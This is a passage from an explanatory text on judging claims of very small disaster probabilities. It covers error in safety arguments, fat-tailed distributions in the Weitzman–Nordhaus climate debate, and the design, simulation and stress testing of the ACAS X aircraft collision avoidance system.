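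In their example, a report gives a disaster a probability of one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the probability of disaster is one in a thousand. The second term is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

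The result depends on both of these guesses:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

The second column is harder to estimate. A flaw in a safety argument does not make the disaster likely, and there may be other reasons to think it won't happen. So the formula does not prove that a risk thought to be small is actually large. It shows that anyone who supports a figure of one in a billion with a single argument also needs grounds for a very small number in one of the first two columns.

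One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the first column. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases. Errors can also stay hidden. For nine years, a standard search routine in the programming language Java contained a mistake that appeared only with very long lists.

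Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by dividing it into the underlying theory, the model built from that theory and the calculation. If each is 99.9% reliable, the chance of at least one flaw is about 0.3%. In the example of the robot and the pedestrian, the model is the weak part. Suppose one pedestrian in a thousand wears clothes that make the camera miss them half the time, while the camera still misses 5% of frames on average. The probability of hitting a pedestrian is then at least 0.001 × 0.5⁶, a thousand times the earlier figure. A designer who had measured only the average would not notice the difference. Importance sampling would not reveal it either, because it estimates the probability under the model, in which the frames are independent.

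Errors can also make the true risk lower than calculated, but Ord and colleagues argue that if the calculated probability is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. They also say that a second, independent argument reduces the uncertainty, even though every argument might be flawed. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is only one in a million. This holds only if the arguments are independent, and two teams' arguments aren't if they use the same accident records or simulator.

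*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to physics experiments that might in theory cause a catastrophe. A physicist at a conference on global risks spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than any plausible chance of a mistake in the calculation.

### Fat tails

Limited data about the spread of outcomes cause a related problem. If losses follow a bell curve with a known spread, a loss six standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about one in a billion. If an analyst has to estimate the spread from nine observations, the correct distribution for the next loss is Student's t distribution, and the probability is about one in 10,000. The losses may be no more variable in the second case, but the analyst can't rule out a much larger spread. Student's t distribution therefore has a fat tail, which means that the probability of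 extreme losses falls slowly as they get larger.

The economist Martin Weitzman built an argument about climate change on this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). It has three steps:

1. People have only limited evidence about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so the distribution of possible damage has a fat tail.
2. In a standard utility function, a little extra consumption becomes more and more valuable as people get poorer, without any upper limit.
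3. The chance of near-total ruin therefore falls more slowly than its harm rises. The expected benefit of setting something aside for the future is infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down.

Weitzman did not conclude that society should spend everything on the climate. Limiting the harm in the model avoids the infinite result, but the recommendation then depends heavily on that limit, for which there is very little evidence. Suppose the probability that a loss exceeds x is 1/√x, for x above 1. The average loss is 19 if the analyst caps losses at 100, 199 with a cap of 10,000, and 1,999 with a cap of one million, even though the observations may be the same in all three cases.

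William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He considers the second assumption unrealistic, because it implies that people would give up almost everything to remove an arbitrarily small chance of extinction. Societies don't treat the risk of asteroids that way.

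Nordhaus seems right that an infinite expected loss is a reason to question the utility function. But Weitzman is still right on the more practical point that the rarest outcomes can dominate the average even when losses are capped, and that a hundred observations may contain none of them. An analyst who reports such an average should show how much it changes with the cap.

### ACAS X from start to finish

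Engineers have taken ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, through most of these steps, from assigning penalties to testing for rare failures. It succeeds the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large aircraft have carried since the 1990s and which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS follows a large set of hand-written rules, whereas ACAS X uses a table that a computer calculates from a Markov decision process (MDP). Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) report in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that regulators have accepted ACAS X as an international standard.

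Engineers could not have compared the two systems by waiting for accidents. According to Katz and colleagues, jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours and fly about 75 million hours a year. At that rate, there is about one collision worldwide every nine years.

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) gives these costs for an early version. A near collision means two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

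| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near collision | 1 |
| Telling the pilot to climb or descend | 0.01 |
| Telling the pilot to do so faster | 0.009 |
| Reversing the instruction | 0.01 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

They chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily", without asking the questions about gambles described in the section on values. A near collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01, so one near collision is as bad as a hundred alerts. Suppose that an alert would reduce the probability of a near collision from 5% to 1%. Staying silent costs 0.05 and alerting costs 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so the system alerts. If an alert would reduce the probability only from 0.5% to 0.1%, staying silent costs 0.005 and alerting costs 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, so the system stays silent.

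Unnecessary alerts can be dangerous. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos explain that such alerts can send an aircraft towards a third one and make pilots less willing to obey. They therefore reject systems that plan for the worst case, which alert far too often because they do so whenever some possible movement of the other aircraft would lead to a near collision.

**The table.** The computer calculates the table as follows:

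1. It describes each situation by the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the seconds until they meet and the current instruction. With 21, 21, 21, 41 and 23 possible values, this gives about 8.7 million states.
2. It starts at the moment when the aircraft meet. States with less than 100 feet between them cost 1.
3. It moves back one second. For each state and each possible instruction, it adds the cost of the instruction to the average cost of the states that may follow. The lowest total becomes the cost of the state.
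4. It repeats this back to 40 seconds before the meeting, and stores the results.

This takes less than a minute on one processor. On board, the system looks up the instruction with the lowest penalty once a second. Since its sensors are imperfect, it averages the penalties over the positions the aircraft may be in. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the aircraft is safe and silence has no penalty, and a 40% chance that silence has a penalty of 0.1. The average penalty for silence is then 0.04, so the system gives an alert, which has a penalty of 0.01, even though the aircraft is most likely safe.

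Some of the table's behaviour surprised TCAS experts. If the two aircraft are at nearly the same height and still some way apart, waiting is often best, because it will soon become clearer which will be higher. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, also show a simplified version that never alerts in the last five seconds, because it assumes that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, which makes a later alert seem useless. Some pilots respond faster, and the actual ACAS X model includes many possible delays.

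The assumption matters because a table optimised for one fixed response can become less safe when pilots behave differently, as Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*. TCAS had a similar weakness. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling him to climb. The other pilot was also descending, as TCAS had instructed, and the system's rules did not allow the reversal of instructions that would have prevented the collision.

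**Simulation.** The engineers tested the table on simulated encounters instead of whole flights because most flights never come near another aircraft. They generated millions of encounters from a statistical model based on nine months of American radar data. They also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had given an alert. Their main measure of safety was the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

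The first tables were safer than TCAS but would have annoyed or confused pilots. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of changes over fifteen months. The first tables reversed their instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter they did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite.

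An infinite cost caused problems in earlier examples because every available policy carried some risk of incurring it. Here the system can always avoid it by keeping its current instruction, so the infinite cost just forbids a second reversal. The system would also accept a near collision rather than reverse twice, which is sensible only if pilots cannot follow a second reversal.

The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS, but more of the disruptive kind that make a pilot climb or descend. The engineers raised the penalty for alerts in general and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the instruction and what the aircraft was already doing. Many of the disruptive alerts then became instructions to level off, which pilots often intended to do anyway.

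By this stage, the engineers were looking at how the system behaved and changing the costs until pilots would accept it, so the costs no longer simply expressed how bad each event was. This is a reasonable way to find values that nobody can state in advance, but it works best for events that happen often in simulation. Experts can examine hundreds of unnecessary alerts and say which ones they dislike, but they can't judge in the same way whether one near collision in a million encounters is too many.

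**Results.** Holland and colleagues report these risk ratios for the last version:

| Near collisions | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by the system | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Not prevented by the system | 1.98% | 0.67% |
| Total | 3.60% | 1.48% |

(The paper prints 1.90% instead of 1.98%, but only the higher figure fits the total and the stated improvement.) ACAS X reduced the risk by 59% compared with TCAS. ACAS X itself caused more than half of the near collisions that remained. It also gave 28% fewer disruptive alerts and about two thirds fewer reversals. Total alerts fell by 50% according to the paper's text and by 59% according to its summary.

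The comparison between the two systems is more reliable than the percentages for either one. A year earlier, Kochenderfer and colleagues had put the risk ratio of TCAS at about 9%. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of 8 if one aircraft has it and by a factor of 62 if both have it and their pilots obey, which are ratios of 12.5% and 1.6%. So even for TCAS, a well-studied system, the figure varies almost eightfold with the assumptions. In the direct comparisons, both systems faced the same encounters, and ACAS X did better each time, by 47% in the earlier study and 59% in the later one.

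The simulations also showed that the designers had left side-by-side approaches to parallel runways out of the MDP. In 2012, ACAS X gave 2,783 more alerts than TCAS during these approaches, an increase of over a third, because it treated normal landings as threats. The designers later calculated a separate table for this situation.

**Stress testing.** Members of the validation team then used adaptive stress testing to look for the most likely near collisions. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator was too complicated to control directly, so the search program chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generators. Ritchie Lee and colleagues reported in 2015 that this method found near collisions more efficiently than random simulation, and that the ones it found were more likely to occur. In some, the aircraft crossed altitudes before a pilot had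 responded to the alert, and in others a pilot moved against the instruction before obeying it.

These failures come from the timing between the system and the people using it, and a designer might not think to simulate them. The team passed its results to the developers. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the team also used this method to compare ACAS X with TCAS. The aim of such a comparison is to find encounters in which only one system fails, because a new system can be safer on average and still be worse in some situations.

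### What a reviewer should ask to see

Someone who has to approve a system on the strength of a claimed disaster probability can ask for the following:

1. **The trials behind the number.** How many were there, how many failed, and has the system changed since? If the claimed probability is far below 3/n, most of the support must come from a model.
2. **The failures in the simulation.** An estimate based on 150 simulated failures of several kinds deserves more trust than one based on three. The developer should also explain which events they made more frequent and why, and show what a separate search for failures found.
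3. **A version in which failures share a cause.** If the calculation multiplies several small probabilities, the reviewer should see what happens when darkness, a power cut or a software error affects all the safeguards at once.
4. **Predictions of common events.** A model of collisions also predicts near misses and alerts, which happen often enough to count. If it gets these wrong, there is little reason to trust it about collisions. For an extrapolation, the developer can forecast a large sample from a small part of it, as Jones and colleagues did.
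5. **A second estimate.** It should come from people who used different data and a different model. Holland and colleagues, for instance, mention a European encounter model alongside the American one.
6. **An allowance for error.** The developer should state how likely the argument is to be flawed and what the risk would then be.
7. **The probability at which the decision would change.** For failures that differ in severity, this means comparing each kind with its own limit, as aviation regulators do.

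The last item can make the others easier to judge. A reviewer can tolerate large errors in the developer's estimate of the probability of disaster if the system would still be worth using at a thousand times that probability. But if the system would be unacceptable at ten times the estimate, the estimate has to be accurate to within a factor of ten, and very few methods can achieve that for a disaster that has never happened.
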